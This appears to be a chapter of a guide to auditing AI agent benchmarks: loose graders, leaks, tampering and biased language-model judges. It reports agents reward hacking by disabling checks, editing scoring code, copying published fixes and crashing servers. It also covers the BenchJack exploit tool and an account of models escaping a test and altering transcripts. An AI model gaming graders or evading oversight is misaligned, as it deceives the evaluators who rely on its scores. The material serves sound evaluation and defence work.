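Some graders check a program's form instead of what it computes. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, where the grader searches a statistical script for five text patterns. One line of code that never runs can match all five, and a solution passes even if it uses random numbers in place of patients' survival times. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-simulation task whose grader gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task's specification and set one error measure to zero.

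### Unrequested changes

A check of the final state may confirm the requested change but miss everything else the agent did. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, one task is to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) repeated the last request, so one coworker received two, and the run still passed. The tests match new requests to the expected ones by recipient but don't count them.

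WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, has a check for unrequested changes. A script in the web page sets a flag if the agent fills in a field that the task didn't mention, but submitting the form loads a new page, which can erase the flag. When Abrich ran the grader once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs with an extra field filled in. When the grader ran after every field, it caught some of the extra entries but still passed runs that filled in a text field last.

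A state check can also give credit for a sign of success when the agent hasn't succeeded. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. One attack extracts data by making the database pause, and the grader checked for it by searching the database log for the command SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated success by 32.5 percentage points, and they corrected the check.

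### How much bad work SWE-bench let through

Two studies led by Boxi Yu rechecked repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The first, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o to write extra tests. When a repair and the reference solution behaved differently on these tests, two of the researchers inspected both. They found that the original tests were inadequate for 26 of the 500 tasks, and that 92 of the 584 repairs that had passed those tests were wrong.

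They also found that the program that reads the test results sometimes misread test names that ran across two lines in the log. Correcting this exposed another 79 wrong repairs, which overlapped slightly with the first group.

Together, the corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 entries (24%) on the December 2024 leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues cite this result as 24% of the top 50 positions being incorrect. The scores changed much less. The leader's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the second entry.

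The second study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found far more false passes. The researchers first wrote tests for code that a repair affected but the existing tests didn't run. They then had a language model write subtly wrong versions of the reference solution that still passed the original tests, and added tests to reject those versions. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the top 30 agents' previously passing repairs (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

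On the same 11,041 repairs, the UTBoost tests rejected only 105. The share of false passes is therefore about 1% or 20%, depending on which tests one trusts. The UTBoost tests probably miss many errors, but some of the other tests' rejections are debatable. In one Django task, 25 repairs failed because they didn't convert a password to text before passing it to another program. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the bug report asks only for a different way of passing the password, so someone has to judge whether a password stored as a number must also work.

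The same method lowered scores by a similar amount on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents score much lower, so a difficult benchmark can still have loose tests.

### Submitting bad work on purpose

An evaluator can look for these faults before any real agent takes the test by submitting several kinds of deliberately bad work:

| Submission | How to make it | What a pass reveals |
|---|---|---|
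| Empty | Return a blank reply and take no action | The task rewards inaction |
| Random | Choose valid answers or actions at random | Luck is enough |
| Constant | Give the same answer or decision in every task | One habit fits many tasks |
| Keyword-only | List every likely answer, or paste in all the source text | The grader matches words and ignores their meaning |
| Half-finished | Stop the reference solution partway through | The checks cover only part of the task |
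| One planted defect | Change one value, condition or step in the reference solution | The checks miss that kind of error |

The evaluator counts the passes separately for each kind. A pooled figure would hide a serious gap, because most graders reject an empty answer and far fewer reject a nearly correct one. For planted defects, the result is a detection rate:

detection rate = defects caught / defects planted

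A grader that rejects 45 of 60 defective solutions has a detection rate of 75%. Its f, the share of bad work that passes, is therefore 25% on those defects.

Software engineers have long used this method, called mutation testing, to check their own tests. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied it to RTLLM v2.0, a benchmark in which models write circuit designs. For 72% of the 46 designs audited, the tests caught fewer than 95% of the planted defects. For three designs they caught none, and for two of those the missed defects included a main output that was the reverse of what it should be.

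Zhang and colleagues tested τ²-bench's grader on defective solutions, made by removing one step from the reference solution or changing one value to a neighbouring one. The grader caught every defect on 89 of the 146 tasks. On another 33, it rejected an empty run but caught only 53% of a task's defects on average, so an agent that missed a step on one of those tasks would pass about half the time. DeepSWE's developers wrote its tests by hand to accept any working implementation, but on 36 of the 106 audited tasks, a reference solution with one block of changes missing still earned full marks.

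A change meant to break a solution may turn out to be harmless. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues cut short the reference solution or corrupted its output in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the results. They checked these 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement, for example because the cut had removed only a printed message. The other 10 were false passes. The tests rejected 89 of the 133 results, so their detection rate was 67% if every change counts as a defect and 90% if the harmless ones are excluded.

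Excluding harmless changes from the count can tempt evaluators to call missed defects harmless, because each exclusion raises the detection rate. Bhadra at first certified all 60 main test programs in GateTruth's own suite as catching at least 95% of defects. After two corrections, only 46 qualified, partly because the method for excluding harmless changes was unsound. Preferably, someone other than the grader's author should decide whether a missed defect is harmless.

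Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is a weaker substitute for the detection rate because a test can run a line without checking its result. In SWE-ABS, tests written only from the bug report and reference solution rejected at least one passing repair on 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests aimed at code that no test had run raised this to 198, and tests aimed at planted errors to 251.

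### How many bad submissions are enough

The formula for repeated failures in the previous section also works here. If a grader passes a share f of bad submissions, it rejects all of n independent ones with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.05 and n = 60, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if a grader rejects all 60, we can say with 95% confidence that it passes less than 5% of such work.

A general shortcut is the rule of three: if none of n bad submissions falsely passes, the upper limit on f is about 3/n. Getting the limit down to 1% therefore takes about 300 bad submissions. The rule applies only when there are no false passes. With one false pass among 60, the limit rises to nearly 8%.

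The submissions also have to be independent. Sixty submissions with the same wrong date in one task provide little more information than one, so an evaluator should spread submissions across tasks and vary their defects.

An upper limit on a grader's false-pass rate covers only the kinds of defect tested, as Abrich's results for AppWorld show. He submitted 168 runs with missing or wrong work, and the tests rejected every one. If those runs had been independent, the rule of three would put the false-pass rate below 2%. He also repeated the last action in 48 correct runs. The repetition added a recorded change in 15 of them, and the tests passed six of those 15, or 40%. Abrich designed the defects after reading the graders' code, so these rates don't estimate how often the tests would pass real agents' errors.

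An evaluator should therefore choose defects that agents are likely to produce, and old transcripts are a good place to find them. Abrich found that the agent had made the same payment request twice in 29 of AppWorld's own failed baseline runs.

### When stricter tests reject good work

Tightening a grader lowers f, but it can also lower s, the share of good work that passes. Take the grader from the first section, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.20, and suppose that stricter tests change both by 10 points, to 0.80 and 0.10. The effect on the total number of wrong verdicts depends on how good the agents are:

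| Good work among 100 attempts | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 false fails + 14 false passes = 17 | 6 false fails + 7 false passes = 13 |
| 60 | 6 false fails + 8 false passes = 14 | 12 false fails + 4 false passes = 16 |

The change helps when most of the work is bad but does harm when most of it is good. An evaluator may still accept the extra false fails if a false pass would be much worse, as it might be in a test of medical software.

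New tests often reject good work. Yu and colleagues inspected their strengthened SWE-bench tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required some incidental feature of the reference solution. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. With those 53 tasks excluded, the tests still rejected 1,683 repairs, or 15.2%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections.

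Some graders are too strict more often than too lenient. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 grader faults from its own test suite, of which 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work. WebArena's text matching makes both kinds of error. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 23 of the matcher's fail verdicts and found that five had rejected acceptable work. With so few verdicts, the true share of fail verdicts that are wrong could be between about 10% and 42%.

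A stricter check can exclude a whole class of agents. For some tasks, WebArena Verified, the repaired version of WebArena, checks for a particular request from the web browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* presents an agent called Baya, which contacts a site's software directly instead of clicking through its pages. Baya can create the forum post that a task requires and still fail because no browser sent the expected request.

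Every new check therefore needs a second run on several correct solutions that differ from one another. Some are easy to make by adding a harmless step to the reference solution, such as an extra lookup. Zhang and colleagues did this for τ²-bench, and the grader accepted every variant. The independently written solutions from the previous section are a harder test.

Abrich followed this procedure when he repaired the AppWorld tests. For the dinner task, he required exactly one new request per coworker who owed money, and he added a similar count to a task about queuing songs. The new tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had accepted. But 12 of those runs made the same changes as the reference solution, so they could not show whether the new counts would reject a correct run that did the job differently.

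## Can the answer be looked up or the score altered?

A test with fair instructions and a thorough check can still produce a meaningless score. An agent that finds the stored answer during the test will pass even a perfect check. If the agent can change the grader's files or write its own score, the check may never examine its work.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) separates these faults by asking whether the agent's action changed what it knew about the answer or what the grader did with an answer already fixed. The first is a leak, remedied by isolating the agent from the answer, and the second is tampering, remedied by putting the grader out of the agent's reach.

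An experiment by Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, shows that fixing one fault leaves the other open. Their agents had to improve three machine-learning programs in a workspace that also held the scoring code and the test data. A script attempted both faults in 120 runs per condition, with the same results for both language models used:

| Protection | Tampering succeeded | Leak succeeded |
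|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clean outside copy of the grader computes the score | 0% | 100% |
| Test data closed during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

Because the script always attacked, the table measures the protections rather than how agents tend to behave. When the language models acted on their own, they tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs and never read the test data. This rate is hard to interpret because the models were small and each of two agent designs supplied half of the runs, so one design may have accounted for every attempt. Protecting the grader added 25% to 31% to the median running time in these runs.

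### What CAISI found in its old transcripts

In late 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched its past transcripts for passes that agents had not earned. It sorted them into solution contamination and grader gaming. Solution contamination is a leak, in which the agent uses information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. In grader gaming, the agent's work scores highly without doing the intended task. This category is broader than tampering because it also includes inadequate work that passes a loose check.

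The search relied on language models, as CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains. Several models read each transcript along with a list of known problems and the intended solution, and rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10. CAISI reported detections with an average of at least 5, and people checked every successful case. The reviewers may have missed some, so Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results for CAISI, present the shares as lower bounds:

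| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Category | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles with a secret string to find) | Found the string or a walkthrough online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for the tests' own cases | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
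| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended security hole | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These shares pool all the models, which hides differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, every case of disabled checks or test-specific code came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed 5 of 498 tasks this way, or 1%. Only o3 passed by reading later code, which it did on two tasks. On Cybench, only o3 and the newer GPT-5 passed with an online answer.

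Failed attempts were far more common. All 14 models in one part of the review tried to guess a secret string on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. All five models reviewed on SWE-bench Verified edited test files, which had no effect because the benchmark restores those files before grading. The low success rates are therefore partly due to protections already in place.

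A score becomes misleading whenever the agent departs from what the evaluator meant to measure, so CAISI does not ask whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule. CAISI's *Background* adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalize models that keep to the intent of the task. If two models are equally good at repairing software and only one copies published repairs, the other will rank lower.

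### What happened when Cursor closed the web

Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, measured the effect of leaks on newer models. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compares scores on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual under two setups. In the open setup, agents could access the web and the project's full history. In the closed setup, Cursor removed the history and blocked network access except for downloads from approved software registries.

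| Benchmark and model | Open | Closed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro: Claude Opus 4.8 (Max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Pro: Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Multilingual: Claude Opus 4.8 (Max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual: Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Multilingual: Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The older Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro. In the Multilingual results, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, led Opus 4.6 by about 3 points in the open setup but trailed it by more than 4 in the closed one, which illustrates CAISI's point about fairness.

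Cursor also had a language model read 731 transcripts of Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without telling it which attempts had passed. According to this audit, 63% of the successful attempts, or about 55% of all tasks, had retrieved the published repair. Yet closing access lowered the score by only 14 points. If the closure affected only those tasks, Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three-quarters of them without the published repair. Counting lookups therefore measures how often the agent used a leak, but the drop in score is needed to measure how much the leak raised its score.

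The open score is also well above the 75.3% that OpenAI's audit implied for a model that passes only sound and low-coverage tasks, while the closed score is slightly below it. Copied repairs are a plausible explanation for the high open score, since a copy of the original repair passes even an unreasonable test.

The size of the gap depends on the setup. Cursor used copies of the test environments from before a SWE-bench update that removed later project history, and agents looked for answers more often when their instructions told them to work without stopping. GPT models generally lost fewer points than the newest Claude models. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it promotes its own benchmark built from private code, but it reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

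### When the agent can reach the grader

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive in the agent's workspace. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could therefore score 100% without doing any of the jobs. They did not report that any published score had benefited from this weakness.

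Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses systematically with BenchJack. They first studied known incidents and sorted the causes into eight patterns, which are the basis of their Agent-Eval Checklist. Its repairs include the following:

| Flaw pattern | Repair |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | Run the grader outside the agent's environment |
| The answers come with the test | Keep answers and scoring criteria out of the agent's reach |
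| The grader runs the agent's reply as code | Treat the reply as data and check its format |
| The agent's text can instruct a language-model judge | Mark that text off clearly from the judge's instructions |
| Text matching is too loose | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| The scoring logic skips a check | Confirm that every kind of task goes through the full check |
| The grader trusts results that the agent could have written | Verify the scoring files and inspect the work elsewhere |
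| The agent has unnecessary permissions | Grant only what the task requires |

BenchJack uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and then build a program that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The program must use the benchmark's normal entry point and take only actions available to a tested model. Across ten benchmarks, the tool reported 219 flaws and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine. On the tenth, AgentBench, it passed most tasks.

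The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how serious they are. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects the whole benchmark is enough to make every score doubtful. Shared environments accounted for relatively few of the 219 flaws but often exposed every task at once.

BenchJack passed nearly all of SWE-bench Verified without solving any of the tasks, whereas CAISI found unearned passes in about 0.3% of its transcripts for the same benchmark. The figures are compatible because BenchJack had read the grader's code and was searching for the highest score. Its result shows what a determined agent could do, while CAISI's shows what five models did when attempting the tasks. An evaluator who uses the score to compare finished models might accept a flaw that no agent has yet exploited. Accepting one is riskier in training, where a model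 makes many attempts and learns from the ones that score well.

Wang and colleagues also tested repairs. After one round of patches, the original programs almost stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of tasks it could pass had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable because the patches did not separate the agent from the grader. Four benchmarks with better separation went through three rounds of attack and repair. All four ended with fewer than 10% of tasks vulnerable, and WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, reached zero.

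A result of zero means BenchJack found no more flaws to exploit. The same coding product, Claude Code, carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so a flaw it tends to overlook could remain after every round.

### Checking for leaks and tampering

An audit can start with a question from the Agent-Eval Checklist. For each input the grader reads, what would happen if the agent controlled it? At the refund desk, the grader should read the shop's refund database directly. If it instead reads a summary file that the agent can edit, the agent can write its own result. The evaluator also has to check what the agent can read. If the order records still contained a field for the expected decision, left over from building the test, the agent could look up the answer in all 100 tasks.

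The safest arrangement is to copy the finished work into a clean environment that the agent has never used and grade it there. This is difficult for coding benchmarks because the grader has to run the agent's code, which may interfere with the tests. Restoring the test files before grading defeated the edits that CAISI observed, but SWE-bench restores only a fixed list of files, and BenchJack found that other files could still influence the result. It is better to copy only the files the task called for and have a program outside the clean environment decide the score. The evaluator can test the arrangement by submitting unfinished work along with a harmless edit to a scoring file, then checking that the edit is gone and the work fails.

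To look for leaks, the evaluator uses the agent's permissions to search the environment for the stored answer and for distinctive phrases from the reference solution. The search should include configuration files, project history and anything left over from earlier runs. CAISI discovered only afterwards that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file. KernelBench had left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where a file search would have missed them.

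An evaluator can limit web access by blocking known sources of the answer or by blocking everything except what the task needs. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, blocked GitHub, which hosts most of the original projects, and hid project history. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that these measures may be incomplete. A blocklist has to include every site with a copy of the answer, and one agent in Cursor's study found a page that reproduced a benchmark's hidden tests and reference solution.

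Comparing scores with and without outside access shows how much access raises the score, but not all of the increase comes from leaked answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Web search raised its score from 15.4% to 24.8%. It scored 20.8% on questions where its searches returned no sites associated with benchmarks, and the researchers estimated the inflation at up to 4%. That estimate assumes that these questions were as hard as those where such sites did appear. Evaluators therefore need the transcripts as well as the scores with and without access.

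An evaluator with limited time should read the most surprising passes first, including passes on tasks thought to be impossible and successes by an agent that fails easier tasks of the same kind. Tasks that every agent passes should also be checked. When Zhu and colleagues saw agents consistently succeed at one kind of attack in CVE-Bench, they found that the agents could directly reach a server they were meant to reach only through the attacked website. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

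If a language model does the reviewing, it should have the intended solution. CAISI found that this made its reviewers much more reliable on security puzzles. CAISI also started with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can discard false alarms but can't recover cases the reviewers missed.

Transcripts are weaker evidence when an agent has escaped its environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped during a security test and attacked another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that the transcripts had been altered. They also report that it is disputed whether the models obtained an answer key, and that independent investigators concluded the target was the scorer. Detecting such an escape requires network and system records that the agent cannot change.

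A benchmark's designers can't promise that future runs will be free of leaks, because leaks depend on the access each evaluator gives the agent and what the agent does with it. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had not. A buyer should therefore ask about the particular run behind a score. Angulo and colleagues reviewed 21 documents where this kind of leak was possible and found only one that fully reported its precautions.

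### When looking things up is part of the job

Programmers routinely search the web, so a test that forbids it may understate what an agent can do at work. CAISI saw agents use the internet legitimately to install software, read documentation and consult a public database of factored numbers for cryptography puzzles. Jain also accepts that some tests should measure how well an agent uses a project's history.

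The evaluator can decide which sources to allow by asking whether the same source would exist for a new problem. An agent fixing a bug that nobody has fixed before would have the programming language's documentation, but no published repair. At the refund desk, the agent would have each new customer's order record and the refund policy, but no stored verdict on what it should do.

Sometimes the answer can be looked up for only some problems. A company that runs old versions of public software will meet bugs that others have already fixed, and a good programmer should find those fixes. If this is true of 10% of the company's bugs, and they otherwise resemble those in SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's expected success rate would be 0.10 × 87.1% + 0.90 × 73.0%, or about 74%, much closer to the closed score than the open one. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because Cursor's closed setup also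 blocked ordinary documentation.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI set different rules for different tests. Its coding tests now run offline, while agents in its security tests can install software and visit approved sites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions, because some had never prohibited walkthroughs and others had prohibited reasonable research. On CVE-Bench, for example, agents may now inspect the target software's source code but may not look up analyses of the security hole.

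Written rules make a test fairer to agents that follow them, but they don't stop other agents from breaking them. Angulo and colleagues don't count an instruction as a protection, because the test would then rely on the system being tested to obey it. CAISI's answer is to enforce the rules as well, by discarding attempts that break them or, where violations are common, by having the grader mark those attempts as failures.

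## When the grader is itself a language model

The refund desk's database check does not measure whether the agent explained a refusal correctly. A person or a language model has to read the message to assess that, and most teams use a language model because there are thousands of attempts to grade. The language model's mistakes then determine s and f, the shares of good and bad work that pass.

### How a judge produces a score

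The evaluation software gives a language-model judge a prompt that normally contains the task, the answer, a rubric and sometimes a reference answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins print several complete prompts in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In the simplest one, the judge gets a conversation and one criterion, and must return a single field, `criteria_met`, set to true or false. For example, if the criterion is that the sentence is all in lowercase, the judge should return false for a reply that begins with a capital letter.

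A language model judge is commonly asked to grade in one of three ways. In pairwise comparison, it gets two answers and picks the better one. In direct assessment, it gives a single answer a numerical score. In rubric-based grading, it answers yes or no for each criterion.

The software then combines these verdicts into a score. In HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every criterion has a weight that the judge doesn't see, and an answer loses points if it meets a criterion that describes a fault. A team may require a weighted total above some threshold or a pass on every criterion. If several judges grade the same answer, the software usually takes a majority vote.

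A judge model sometimes returns no usable verdict. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on students' programs, and 9.7% of the verdicts were missing because the judge's output did not fit the required format. Whoever computes the score has to decide how to count missing verdicts, as with the τ-bench attempts that the grader never examined. Counting them all as failures lowers the score for no good reason.

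### Characteristic errors

Language-model judges sometimes make simple mistakes. In one WebArena task, an agent had to work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge accepted this. Zhu and colleagues point out that WebArena used this judge without first checking its accuracy or consistency.

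Judges can also reward length. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the models that wrote the answers. Some of this preference may be justified, because longer answers can be more complete and completeness was one of the five criteria. But the researchers also cite an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores when paired with unrelated questions.

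*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that answer length had almost no effect on verdicts. For each of 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between answers was below 0.011. A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a judge ignores length, because a penalty for padding and a reward for completeness can cancel out. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found both tendencies in its Claude and GPT-4o judges, while its Gemini and Llama judges favoured longer answers regardless of content.

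There is less evidence on whether judges favor confident answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that judges reward an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar warning, but neither gives a figure. An evaluator can measure the effect by writing the same wrong answer in a hesitant and a confident tone and comparing the verdicts.

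When a language model compares two answers, their order can decide which one wins. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs for which the better answer was known. The judges' original choice was right 60% to 69% of the time when swapping the answers did not change the winner, but only 47% to 51% of the time, close to chance, when it did.

The same model can favour the first answer in one test and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini usually chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on text summaries and found 329 pairs where its choice depended on the order. In 273 of these, it chose whichever summary was shown second. Evaluators therefore have to measure order effects on the kind of answers the judge will grade. They can also show each pair in both orders and record a tie when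 the winners differ, as Pombal and colleagues do.

Rubric-based grading avoids comparing answers, but the order of the rubric's items can still affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from a fixed order with scores from a balanced mix of orders, and the top-ranked answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Judges also favour their own answers. All eight models in the medical study ranked the same answers, so Ansari and colleagues could compare the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The advantage was about the same for answers from the judge's model family, although that figure includes the judge's own answers. The bias fell slightly when the judges were told who wrote each answer, so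 they were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so the study shows how the models differ from one another but not which is closest to expert opinion.

Pombal and colleagues removed that uncertainty by using programming problems, where tests show which criteria a program fails. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed criterion as passed when the program was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Models that program well make errors that are harder to spot, which could explain part of this gap. When the researchers split the problems into four groups by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was zero in the easiest group and between 7 and 15 in the other three. GPT-5 judged 97% of all criteria correctly, so even a large ratio involved few verdicts. On HealthBench, its preference for its own answers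 amounted to about 4 points out of 100, enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

A model grader can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, and on 28% of the questions more than a fifth did. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on more ordinary pairs may be steadier. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict.

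Repeating the grading removes only random error. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest order effects, yet they gave nearly the same verdicts every time, so a team that measured only consistency would have considered them excellent.

Finally, an answer may contain text that affects the judge's verdict without improving the work, such as self-praise or a message addressed to the judge. Separating the answer from the judge's instructions helps, but the evaluator should also add such text to some bad answers and count how many more of them pass.

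### Why raw agreement misleads

To validate a judge, evaluators usually have people grade a sample of the same answers and report how often the judge agrees with them. Suppose people pass 80 of 100 answers, the judge also passes 80, and they agree on 80. Only one table fits these numbers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| People fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
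| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

An agreement of 80% sounds respectable, but much of it could come from chance. If the judge picked 80 answers to pass at random, it and the people would both pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

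κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A judge that passes everything would also agree with people on 80 of these 100 answers, but its kappa would be 0.

An evaluator can't tell from kappa what kind of mistakes the judge makes. In the table, the judge passes 70 of the 80 good answers, so s is 0.875, and 10 of the 20 bad ones, so f is 0.5. Kappa also depends on the proportion of good and bad answers. If 95 of the 100 answers were good and s and f stayed the same, raw agreement would rise to about 86% while kappa would fall to about 0.20. Evaluators therefore need to report agreement separately for good and bad answers.

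*Beyond Consensus* shows that a high overall agreement rate can hide a judge's failure to reject invalid feedback. Experts labelled feedback that six models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the 14 judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time. A judge that accepted everything would agree with them slightly more often, about 92.5% of the time.

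The worst single judge misestimated one model's share of valid feedback by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of the 14 judges cut the largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 after Jain and colleagues recovered most of the missing verdicts. But the judges all tended to accept feedback, so the majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When the researchers instead rejected any feedback that at least four judges considered invalid, they rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed the experts' labels to find that four was the best threshold, so voting did not replace human grading.

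Better models still show a gap between agreement and kappa. In tests by Norman and colleagues on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by experts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of the 21 judges, at 0.51, and its raw agreement was 85%. The gap is due partly to chance agreement and partly to the agreement figure leaving out answers that people considered tied.

A random sample may contain too few bad answers to measure f. If 7.5% of answers are bad, 200 hand-graded answers will include about 15 bad ones. If f is near one half, the estimate would be uncertain by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The evaluator can add known bad answers, such as reference answers with planted defects, but should report their results separately because real errors may be harder to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends publishing both of a judge's error rates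 with confidence intervals.

### Writing a rubric the judge can apply

Some disagreements between judges and experts come from the rubric. Anthropic applies its two-expert standard to each criterion as well as to the task, because vague rubrics produce inconsistent verdicts. At the refund desk, two experts could easily disagree about whether a reply is "professional and helpful". They are more likely to agree about whether the reply tells the customer that the shop will not pay a refund, and whether the reason it gives is in the policy.

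Each verdict should cover one criterion. If a criterion asks for a reply that is "polite and correct", the judge has to decide how to grade a polite reply that is wrong, and the developer can't tell from a failure which quality was missing. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each aspect of the work. This has a small drawback, since Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when the judge received one criterion at a time than when it received the whole list. They also found more self-preference on negative criteria than on positive ones.

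The judge should be able to answer "unknown". If it has only the agent's message, it can't tell whether the agent looked up the right order, and a forced yes or no would be a guess. When the judge answers "unknown", the evaluator can supply the missing record or ask a person to decide. Leaving these cases out of the score would make the agent look better than it is if most of them were bad work.

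Code should check whatever it can. It can compare the amount in a refund message with the order record. It would also have caught the error in WebArena's travel task if the instructions had asked for the total as a single number. The language model then only has to judge what requires reading, such as whether the explanation makes sense.

### A test of agreement, abstention and robustness

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested all three on students' short answers to science questions. Their judge, the open model Qwen 2.5-72B, received the question, a reference answer and the grading guidelines. With two labels, correct and incorrect, it matched the human label 76% of the time (kappa 0.51). With five labels, including "partially correct" and "irrelevant", agreement fell to 57% (kappa 0.34). The judge was generally more lenient than the human graders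 and often labelled irrelevant answers as partially correct. A yes-or-no criterion is therefore safer than a scale unless the distinctions on the scale matter to users.

To test abstention, the researchers ran the judge ten times on each answer and left the answer to a person if too few runs agreed. They then raised the required level of agreement:

| Labels | Share graded by the judge | Accuracy on that share |
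|---|---|---|
| Two, loosest rule | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two, strictest rule | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five, loosest rule | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five, strictest rule | 54.0% | 64.1% |

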